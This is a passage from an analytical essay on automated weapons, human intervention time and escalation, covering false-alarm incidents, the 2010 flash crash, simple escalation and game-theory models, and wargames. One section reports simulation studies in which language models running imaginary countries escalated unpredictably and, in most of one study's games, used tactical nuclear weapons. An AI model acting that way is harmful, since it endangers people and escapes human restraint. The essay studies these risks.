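Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false until after his decision, when ground radars that should have picked up the missiles detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. The NORAD officers rejected their alarm because other sensors contradicted it, but Petrov rejected his mainly because it did not look like the war he expected. That reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real but small attack, and it might have led him to believe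 the false alarm if the clouds had produced a hundred false launches instead of five.

Neither Petrov nor the officers at NORAD could launch anything themselves. Other people would have had to act on their mistakes before a war began, and proposals for automated retaliation would weaken that check. The Patriot battery and the Tor crew, by contrast, could kill people within seconds of making a mistake.

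### A drone boat that did not stop

Crews can also recognise a fault at once and still fail to prevent harm. In mid-2025, during US Navy tests of unmanned boats off California, one of the boats suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical help, according to a Reuters investigation published that August. Sources told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human mistakes caused this accident and a later collision between two drone boats.

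Hehir mentions this test. If her figure of three minutes without control is right, the operators had nearly as much time as Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes. The boats were unarmed, so the test provides no evidence about targeting, but a failed stop command would be just as useless on an armed boat.

### The cases compared

In the table, a machine error means that the system gave its users a false picture, even if every component worked as designed.

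| Case | What the machine showed | Time people had | Separate evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Friendly aircraft labelled as a missile | About 1 minute | Almost none, as the battery had only a radio relay | Machine error missed, 2 dead |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile that was not there, or a mislabelled aircraft | Not published | Another Patriot, which made the same error | Machine error missed and an order misunderstood, 1 dead |
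| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code, which was correct | 3 min 40 s | Altitude readings and a timetable, both misread | Human error, 290 dead |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Airliner on a false bearing, after a setup mistake | About 45 s | Command centre, which the message did not reach | Human error, 176 dead |
| NORAD, 1979 | Exercise data shown as a massive attack | Minutes | Radars and satellites that saw no launch | Human error caught |
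| NORAD, 1980 | Missile numbers that kept changing | Minutes | Silent sensors and conflicting screens | Machine error caught |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | About 5 minutes | Ground radar, but only after he decided | Machine error caught |
| Drone boat, 2025 | No warning reported | 3 minutes, on Hehir's account | The boat was in plain view | Fault of mixed origin, not stopped in time |

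The categories overlap. Programmers chose the criteria that misclassified a Tornado as a missile, and a misaligned Tor radar gives false bearings no matter who is to blame for the misalignment. A useful test is whether a careful operator who read the display correctly would have been misled. On the Vincennes, she would not have been, so the loss of Iran Air 655 is not evidence that people fail to catch machines' errors. If anything, it supports using software to check people, since a program that announced "this aircraft is climbing" might have saved 290 lives.

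### Why some crews were right

As far as the records show, the people in the table who rejected false alarms had about five minutes or more, and everyone who shot down an aircraft had less than four. But time alone may not explain the difference, because the nuclear officers also had several kinds of sensor and would not have been the first to die if they guessed wrong.

The Tornado case is the best evidence that time alone can help, because the inquiry thought a short delay would probably have let new information arrive and correct the label, without the crew doing anything clever. On the Vincennes, extra minutes brought in more false reports, and Rogers became surer of the wrong answer. The F/A-18 was lost after somebody, without realising what would follow, ended a pause that commanders had added for safety.

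Access to independent information explains more of the outcomes than the time available does. NORAD's officers could check with stations whose sensors did not depend on the faulty computers. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters and no view of the wider air picture, and the Tor crew's message never reached its command centre. In the F/A-18 case, the crews had a second source, but it was likely to go wrong in the same way as the first, and it did more harm than having none. However, the Vincennes crew had good information and misread it, and Petrov reached the right answer before he had any firm evidence.

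Those two exceptions are easier to explain by what people expected. The Vincennes was in a battle, and its crew saw an attacker. Petrov was also on duty in a frightening month, but he had a definite idea of how a nuclear war would start, and five missiles did not match it. People who expect an attack in general seem to accept a false alarm, while those who know what a real attack should look like can test the alarm against that knowledge. Patriot crews had been taught about missiles of every kind, rather than specifically those Iraq had.

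Training is the hardest of the four to judge separately, because it produces many of the operators' expectations. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, yet according to Hawley, the Army's board thought Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training. Both can be true, since a crew can pass every Army test without ever having practised disbelieving the computer. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to question the system's labels. Hawley reported that similar errors kept occurring in tests when events departed from the script, and he complained that crews moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

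The F/A-18 accident points to a narrower kind of training, in exactly what one's own system will do next. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examined the Tornado accident using a method developed by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The method is based on the view that most accidents happen because a controller's mental picture of a process does not match the process. In the F/A-18 accident, the tactical director believed there was a gap between "ready" and "fire" when there was none. More time to study the radar track would not have corrected that belief, though it might have given somebody else a chance to remind him.

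Independent information looks like the best single explanation, as long as people have enough time to obtain it and do not expect an attack so strongly that they explain it away. This is a judgement based on eight incidents, which are too few to statistically separate four explanations that mostly vary together. Someone who thinks time matters most could reasonably disagree after reading the same table.

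### What the famous cases leave out

These incidents are famous because they ended in disaster or nearly did. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) base their study of air-defence operators on Iran Air 655, flight 752, the Patriot accidents and the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Friendly or civilian aircraft were shot down in all of them. Cases chosen this way can show how supervision fails, but not how often, because they exclude every crew that hesitated and was right.

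People must have corrected some automated weapons' mistakes in time. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 war. The Register (2004) quotes an eyewitness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" He may well have saved an aircraft. When nothing is shot down, there is usually no board of inquiry or published timeline, so a successful correction may be known only from anecdotes.

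The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 war. Counting how often the system labeled those aircraft hostile, and how often a person rejected the label, would be more useful than another analysis of the Tornado accident. It would show what share of the machine's errors crews caught, and whether they caught more when they had more time.

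NORAD comes closest to having a count of how often operators judged alarms correctly. After the 1980 alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that in 18 months the warning system had produced 147 false indications serious enough for staff to assess whether North America was under attack. Staff correctly judged all 147 to be false. If each alarm were an independent test of equal difficulty, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2 per cent, or roughly two failures a year at that frequency of alarms.

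## How automated forces could escalate before people step in

In 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD caused a false warning of Soviet missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. No Soviet program reacted to the engines, so the situation did not escalate while staff checked the alarm. In a flash war, the other side's machines would react within seconds, and their reaction would look like proof that the alarm was real.

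The following example is invented. Two rival navies, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait with armed drones and automated ships.

1. A Blue drone swerves towards a Red ship to avoid a flock of birds.
2. Red's software treats a sudden approach as a possible attack and points a targeting radar at the drone.
3. Blue's software treats a targeting radar as preparation to fire and jams it.
4. Red's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and shoots the drone down.
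5. Blue's software treats the loss of the drone as an attack and fires at the ship.

All the machines have worked as designed, and an officer who reviewed any one of these rules alone would probably approve it. If each step takes a second, Blue fires at the ship about five seconds after the drone encountered the birds. An alert operator who needs 10 seconds to catch an error would still be working out why the drone swerved.

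Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because neither navy has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries cannot rehearse such encounters and that nobody can predict all the possible outcomes.

### A model of escalation

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose each round of action and reaction multiplies the level of force, such as the number of attacks, by a growth factor *g*, and *n* rounds pass before people intervene:

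final level = starting level × gⁿ

If people need 60 seconds to intervene, the force reaches these multiples of its starting level:

| Growth factor | One 60-second round | Six 10-second rounds | Sixty 1-second rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 19 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.77 | 304 |

Faster exchanges worsen escalation only if the rule the automated forces follow already escalates, meaning that its growth factor per round is above 1. With a growth factor of 1.1, fighting increases by 10 per cent if there is time for one round before people step in, but 304-fold if rounds are short enough to fit 60 into the same time. With a growth factor of 1, speed makes no difference. Below 1, speed helps, because the fighting dies away before anyone has to stop it.

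A government can reduce the danger by shortening the time until people step in or by changing the rule that sets how much force each round adds. When each round adds 10 per cent, cutting the time from 60 seconds to 30 lowers the final level of force from 304 to 17. Keeping the time at 60 seconds but halving the increase to 5 per cent lowers it to 19.

Delay matters more here than it did for a single faulty weapon. When the forty drones in the earlier example attacked friendly trucks, doubling the correction time doubled the number of wrong attacks. In this model, doubling it from 60 to 120 seconds raises the final level from 304 to about 93,000.

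The escalation would stop growing when the militaries had no more weapons to add. If each side has 100 drones and only one on each side attacks at first, all of them will be attacking after 49 one-second rounds. The realistic danger is that every weapon within reach joins the fight in under a minute.

The growth factor is the product of both sides' responses. If Red and Blue each answer every attack with 1.05 times the force they received, the factor is about 1.1, although each would think its own response almost exactly proportionate. One side can stop the growth alone. If Blue answers with 1.3 times the force and Red with 0.7, the factor is 0.91 and the fighting dies down, but Red has to accept more fire than it returns.

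Altmann and Sauer point to a real loop of this kind, in which two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in April 2011. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed it, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by a factor of about 1.27, even though the first program was always undercutting its competitor.

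The sellers' programs changed their prices about once a day. At that pace, a $100 book would take about 52 days to reach $23.7 million, and at one change a second it would take about 52 seconds. Even at about one change a day, the price became absurd before a seller intervened, though nobody had bought the book.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is the best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to an outcome nobody wanted. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares.

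Traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen 55 per cent since early morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade extremely fast and avoid holding much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, but they traded nearly 140,000, mostly passing contracts back and forth. According to the official report's summary, the fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although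 the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

The price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

As a rough model of how the fund's rule could increase its own selling, suppose each contract the program sold changed hands *m* times during the next minute. The program would count those trades as volume and sell another 0.09 × *m* contracts. If *m* were 5, it would sell 0.45 contracts for each one it had sold the minute before, and the effect would fade. If *m* were above about 11, it would sell more than one, and its sales would keep growing.

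The feedback loop was probably weaker than the program's rule implies, because the program seems to have fallen behind its target of nine per cent of trading volume. High-frequency traders traded about 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the volume, so total trading was roughly 420,000 contracts. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, more than the 35,000 the program sold in the whole 13 minutes up to 2:45.

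At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated that the price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues, who examined the trading records, also recommend wider use of short pauses. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news had caused the fall. A pause in a military crisis would be similarly limited if the attack were real.

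The five-second pause stopped the programs from reacting to one another, and traders who had already watched the price fall for several minutes could place orders to buy. It is unlikely to have worked by giving anyone time to reason about the crash from scratch, since people in the motorway experiment needed more than five seconds to understand a simple traffic scene. The pause is therefore better evidence for interrupting machines than for relying on human judgement.

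The fund's program ran for about 19 minutes, so in principle somebody at the company could have switched it off. It was still selling when prices were rising again. The crash is often described as too fast for people to stop, which is truer of its last 15 seconds than of the whole event.

The same company had made another very large sale within the previous year. That time it traded partly by hand, used programs that took price and time into account, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it used a cruder rule and finished in 20 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by getting ahead of slower traders as the price moved.

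Human caution also did harm that afternoon. As the E-Mini fell, many firms' trading systems paused themselves so that staff could assess the situation, and a significant number of firms then left the market altogether. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 level.

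A trading pause imposed on everyone at once helped, whereas firms that paused separately left the rest with nobody to trade with. That harm would not carry over to war, because a force that stops shooting does not deprive its enemy of anything the enemy needs. But no authority above states can halt both sides at once, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and nobody can undo a sinking the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

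### Market events faster than people

The flash crash took minutes, but the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues studied price movements that ended before a person could react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argued that markets behave differently at those speeds.

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the work, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, some lasting only 25 thousandths of a second.

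The statistical pattern of these market events changed when they lasted less than about one second. For crashes, the change was complete at around 650 milliseconds, which Johnson and colleagues compare with the time a chess grandmaster takes to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpret this as the point where people no longer take part and machines alone set the price.

They attribute the frequent extreme events to crowding. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, and the number of simple strategies is limited, so many programs use the same ones. When *N* traders act independently, their choices partly cancel out and price swings grow with the square root of *N*, but when they crowd into the same strategies, the swings grow in proportion to *N*. Going from 100 traders to 10,000 makes the swings 10 times larger if the traders act independently and 100 times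 larger if they crowd.

The same could happen to weapons if rival militaries adopt similar simple rules because they need speed. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson suggested that his findings might help deal with cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare, but his data came entirely from share prices.

More recent work casts doubt on whether these events are runaway reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. In both years, the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the largest price jumps tended to follow very little trading. This suggests that traders had cancelled their orders, leaving so few near the current price that a single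 new order could move it a long way. Human traders, as well as programs, can cancel orders or place a large one.

Henrichs and colleagues conclude that their evidence fits "a liquidity-driven rather than a reaction-driven mechanism", though they do not rule out others. If they are right, many of these events are a single large step rather than a series of small steps that build on each other. An event can be too fast for people to stop without involving any escalation, so the 18,520 events in Johnson's count should not all be treated as small flash wars.

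### How well the comparison with war holds

A sell order reaches an exchange almost at once, but ships and missiles take time to move. Suppose two fleets are 50 kilometres apart. If each sailed toward the other at 30 knots, they would meet in about 27 minutes. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cross the same distance in nearly 3 minutes.

Those minutes of flight time delay the damage, but not necessarily the other side's response. Software that detects a launch can retaliate before the missile arrives, so both fleets could empty their launchers while the first missile was still in the air. People could then use the remaining time only to prevent further launches, or to abort missiles already in flight if they have that capability.

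The pace of escalation therefore depends partly on how early each side can detect a launch. In the earlier illustration, a ship's own radar detected a low-flying missile at about 28 kilometres. If the enemy launched it from 50 kilometres away, the ship would detect it about 73 seconds after launch. When each round of attack and retaliation takes that long, people have time to step in. A radar aircraft overhead would report the launch much sooner, which would give the crew more time to defend the ship but also let automated retaliation begin earlier.

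Weapon stocks also limit how many rounds an exchange can last. A ship that has fired all its missiles usually has to return to port to reload. The fastest physical exchanges would be between weapons already very close together, like the rival swarms that Altmann and Sauer imagined.

Electronic and cyber attacks can reach their targets almost instantly. A jamming signal crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, and data can reach another continent in about a tenth of a second. Robert Work's exception for things faster than human reaction covered both electronic and cyber warfare.

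Fast exchanges in electronic and cyber warfare need not escalate steeply. A jammer cannot exceed its maximum power, and the other side's radios work again once it is switched off. Breaking into a well-defended network often takes weeks or months of preparation, so a program cannot produce a stronger attack every second. Much automated cyber defence blocks traffic or disconnects machines, which tends to lower the level of conflict.

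An electronic exchange is more worrying when it spills over into a physical one. A ship whose radar is suddenly jammed may respond as if a missile attack has begun, as Red did in the strait. Jamming can also cut communications with the people who might call the weapons back. A flash war seems most plausible where a very fast electronic exchange can trigger launches automatically.

War also lacks the incentive that ends most market crashes. When shares become cheap enough, people can make money by buying them, which pushes the price back up. Few people would profit from intervening to stop a fight between two swarms of autonomous weapons.

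Trading programs interact every day, and their owners can learn from small failures, whereas two militaries' weapons might first interact during the worst crisis in decades. Market data could therefore overstate how easily weapons would escalate or understate how badly they would behave when they did, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

### What wargames have tested

No flash war has happened, so researchers have turned to wargames, in which people play the governments or commanders in an imagined crisis. The wargame most relevant to speed comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues report that the speed of those systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation".

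Players also gave their systems different levels of autonomy to show resolve. A government that gave its systems more autonomy for this reason would also leave both sides less time to change course. According to the same study, machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. In the model, they would then miss the other side's attempts to bring the growth factor below 1.

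RAND's game shows that experienced people can imagine a plausible way for speed to lead to escalation. How likely this is remains unclear from the game, because it was an exploratory exercise with no comparison games in which the same forces reacted more slowly. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with the same rules for opening fire, changing only how long the machines waited. RAND recommended more games with other scenarios.

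Altmann and Sauer think governments use force more readily when drones keep their own soldiers out of danger, and cite a 2016 wargame at CNAS in support. But governments may also be slower to retaliate when the aircraft they lose is a drone. The American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals similar crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and those who had lost a drone escalated less. He checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases.

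After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg's result suggests that replacing crews with machines could lower the growth factor, which is a reason to worry less about flash war. But his wargames did not test speed, because people made every decision about retaliation at a human pace. Software would limit retaliation in the same way only if someone had programmed it to treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crew.

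### Language models as crisis leaders

Another group of experiments puts large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models in three scenarios, one peaceful at the start, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would behave.

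For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate teams of such players. The experts and the models agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' behaviour depended on how the researchers had instructed them.

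In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give way completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive as a stated deadline approached.

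That last result is the closest these simulations come to testing time pressure, but it concerns how many turns remain, not how quickly the sides react. All three studies proceed in turns, so a model that took two seconds over each turn would reach the same outcome as one that took two hours, provided they made the same choices. The simulations can help show whether a model's decisions tend to escalate, which corresponds to the growth factor, but they provide almost no evidence about how many rounds would pass before people intervened.

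Results from wargames with AI players need careful interpretation, even as evidence about choices, because a model playing a president may be imitating the dramatic fiction in its training data. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers should calibrate both the AI players and the games before relying on the results.

### Whether technology drives escalation

Speed is only one of the ways AI might lead to war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes earlier writing that also mentions shifts in how states see the balance of power, and planners who rely on brittle software they do not understand. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype about how far military AI will transform deterrence and contrasts it with more cautious work.

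In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used evidence from the Cold War to argue that technology rarely drives escalation by itself. A government willing to risk escalation for political or strategic reasons looks for weapons and plans that suit its aims. A new weapon may then be a necessary step toward a larger war without being the reason for it.

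The outbreak of the First World War supports her argument. Governments had more than five weeks between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. Telegrams and railways were slow by modern standards, and leaders had many opportunities to reconsider, yet their alliances and mobilisation plans kept drawing in more countries. In the model's terms, the growth factor was well above 1, and the long rounds did not stop the escalation.

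Talmadge's argument also fits the flash crash, which began when a company chose a crude selling rule. If the rules for opening fire matter most, governments should worry less about how fast their weapons react and more about what the weapons do in response. For example, a system that only shoots down incoming missiles would add little to escalation even if it reacted in milliseconds, as long as it identified the missiles correctly.

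Technology can affect whether people can still abandon a bad rule. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed in principle to attack the missile site responsible if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy decided to wait, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba.

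An automated system programmed with the agreed rule would have attacked the site. If it had done so within seconds, Kennedy would have had no chance to decide whether to retaliate. Instead, he had hours in which to notice that the rule no longer suited the situation and that the Soviet government might not have ordered the shooting. Several of his advisers wanted to retaliate, however, so a different president with the same number of hours might have escalated.

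## Why militaries choose speed, and when they are right

A government may believe that human delay makes war safer and still remove it, because it fears that a rival will do so first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Two states, Blue and Red, each decide whether their weapons must wait for a person before attacking. A higher number is a better result for the state that receives it.

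| | Red keeps the delay | Red drops the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps the delay** | Blue 3, Red 3 | Blue 1, Red 4 |
| **Blue drops the delay** | Blue 4, Red 1 | Blue 2, Red 2 |

If Blue and Red both keep the delay for human reaction, they have few accidents and neither has an edge. If only Blue drops it, Blue's weapons fire first in most encounters, which puts Red at a disadvantage. If both drop it, neither has an edge, but they have more accidents than if both had kept it.

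Blue does better without the delay whatever Red does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Red keeps the delay, and 2 instead of 1 if Red drops it. The same is true for Red, so both drop it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the 4. Suppose accidents are so costly that dropping the delay alone pays only 2.5. If Red keeps the delay, Blue now does best to keep it too. If Red drops it, Blue should still drop it, so Blue's choice depends on what it expects Red to do. If *p* is the probability that Red keeps the delay, Blue's average results are:

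keeping the delay: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

dropping the delay: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Keeping the delay is better for Blue only if *p*, the probability that Red shows restraint, is above two-thirds. A Blue government that was 60 per cent sure of Red's restraint would drop the delay because it didn't trust Red enough, even though it had no wish to exploit Red.

Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether being the only side to drop the delay is worth 4 or 2.5. Leaders can also get this wrong. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new AI application at first, then trust it too little, and judge it correctly only with experience. During the early enthusiasm, a government could believe it would get 4 when the true figure was 2.5. If both governments made that mistake, they would each get 2 when they could have had 3.

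The table also leaves out later periods. With the original numbers, a state that drops the delay gains 1 in each period until its rival responds, then loses 1 in each period after that. If the rival would respond within months, keeping the delay looks sensible. But the delay may be a software setting that outsiders cannot easily check, and a war might end before the rival caught up.

### The fear of shooting second

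Fast weapons may also tempt a government to attack first. Early in the nuclear age, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents could become victims of their expectations about each other. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, perhaps out of the same fear, and so shoot first in self-defence.

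In Schelling's model, each side scores 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone scores 0.5 and its victim scores −0.5, so neither has any reason to start a war on purpose. Schelling then adds a chance that each side will attack when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side and the opponent intends to wait, waiting scores 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4. At 80 per cent, waiting scores 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

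Fear does not build up gradually in this model. It changes nothing until the chance of a mistaken attack passes a threshold, and then both sides attack. A side will wait as long as:

opponent's chance of attacking by mistake < 1 − h

Here *h* is the amount the attacker gains and the victim loses in a surprise attack. In the example *h* was 0.5, so the threshold was 50 per cent. If faster weapons raised *h* to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

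Autonomous weapons could raise *h* if a swarm could destroy its rival before the rival reacted. They could also make mistaken attacks more likely. Human delay reduces that risk, but if only one side has the delay and the enemy knows, the enemy may gain more by striking first, because the slower side cannot reply in time.

In Schelling's model, each side also chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. When Blue makes its system more sensitive, Red is more likely to be attacked by mistake and usually has reason to make its own more sensitive, which puts Blue in more danger. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure. Human review before an autonomous weapon fires is similarly hard for an enemy to observe.

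His remedy was to make shooting first pointless. Two gunfighters who both expect to live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim have little reason to draw early, and less need to react at once to what might be a false alarm. In the table of Blue and Red, if Blue's forces could absorb the first blow well enough to get 2.2 against a faster rival instead of 1, and Blue got only 2.5 by dropping its delay while Red kept its own, Blue would do best to keep the delay whatever Red did.

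Wars have rarely broken out mainly because one side expected an imminent attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Surprise can be a great advantage in such a war. In 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning. Reiter's count is a good reason not to exaggerate the danger, but it comes from a time when people had to order every attack.

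Horowitz describes a modern form of the same fear, in which leaders expect to lose before they have time to think. According to NTI, he warned that this fear could encourage leaders of nuclear countries to automate their ability to strike first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also predicts that countries will accept riskier automation if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. On this reasoning, North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. While the new B-21 bomber was in development, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop" for the nuclear mission.

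Horowitz also argues that a rapid defeat would not necessarily push nuclear powers into using nuclear weapons, because they already plan for losing a conventional war. The risk of nuclear use is greater where the same communications systems carry both conventional and nuclear orders, because an attack on one would also threaten the other.

### What speed buys

Militaries have the strongest case for speed when many weapons arrive together. Suppose 40 drones reach a base within a minute and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each interception. She can approve 12, and the other 28 get through even if she makes no mistakes. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general Deptula points out that navies have relied on Phalanx's automatic defence for decades. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, also has a fully autonomous mode.

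Militaries are right to automate this kind of defence. If a person had to approve every shot, people on the base would die. A commander can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode and keep friendly aircraft out of its way, which Patriot's users failed to do in 2003.

The argument for speed does not apply to every use of autonomous weapons. An attack on 40 parked lorries, for example, does not need to be finished in a minute. Large attacks can also be slow. When Iran sent more than 300 drones and missiles towards Israel in April 2024, the drones took hours to arrive.

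Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons strengthen deterrence. The US Air Force is building uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters and bombers, and because they cost less, it could buy enough of them to make up for a shrinking fleet. An enemy facing more aircraft would be less likely to gamble on a quick victory. He thinks Russia or China might take that gamble if they had a large lead in autonomous weapons.

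This argument depends mostly on the drones' low cost and large numbers. A large fleet that waited for human approval could also deter an attack, provided that enough drones survived the first strike and their radio links held.

A strong defence can also frighten the other side. Luke O'Brien, an American analyst of weapons of mass destruction, explains in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia has long feared the United States could destroy most of its missiles in a first strike with precision weapons, then shoot down the rest with missile defences. He thinks Russia built several of its new nuclear weapons to get through those defences.

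Deptula accepts that autonomous weapons carry "real risks" of an arms race and crisis instability. He doubts that treaties would help and prefers a strong deterrent and confidence-building measures such as visible testing. He calls it self-defeating for one country to restrain itself while its enemies build what they like. He is right if speed decides the fighting, because the restrained country then gets a payoff of 1. It is much less clear that he is right about weapons whose accidents would do more harm than their speed does good.

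Faster analysis can give leaders more time. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. According to O'Brien, analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the ship might have delivered nuclear warheads there. Software that connected the photographs within minutes could have given them that information in time to use it.

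This kind of speed gives people more time to decide, but only if the software is reliable. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train missile-warning software on simulated attacks because real ones are so rare. The extra time also disappears if commanders use it to attack more targets.

The case for speed also rests partly on doubts about human judgement. Deptula expects well-designed software to misidentify fewer targets than people do, because time pressure, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect it. Kevin Jon Heller complains that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier. The crew of the Vincennes misread a correct display, which is good evidence for both arguments.

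But a person can also check the machine's work, so the choice is rarely between a machine and a person working alone. Suppose software selects 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 2 per cent of the correct targets. She prevents 5 wrongful attacks and blocks about 20 justified ones. If the targets are incoming missiles, letting 20 through is far worse than making 5 wrongful attacks, unless those attacks would hit airliners. If the targets are fuel depots, someone can review the 20 again the next day.

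Deptula himself gives a good argument for slowness. Uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer, so they can take as much time as they need to be sure of a target. They also have no pilot aboard whose life depends on shooting first. His claim that selecting targets keeps autonomous weapons from being indiscriminate is weaker, since they can select the wrong ones.

He also believes that the side that finds and attacks targets faster can end a war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides. That can happen, but a fast campaign does not always end a war quickly. American forces took about three weeks to capture Baghdad in 2003, but they did not leave Iraq until 2011.

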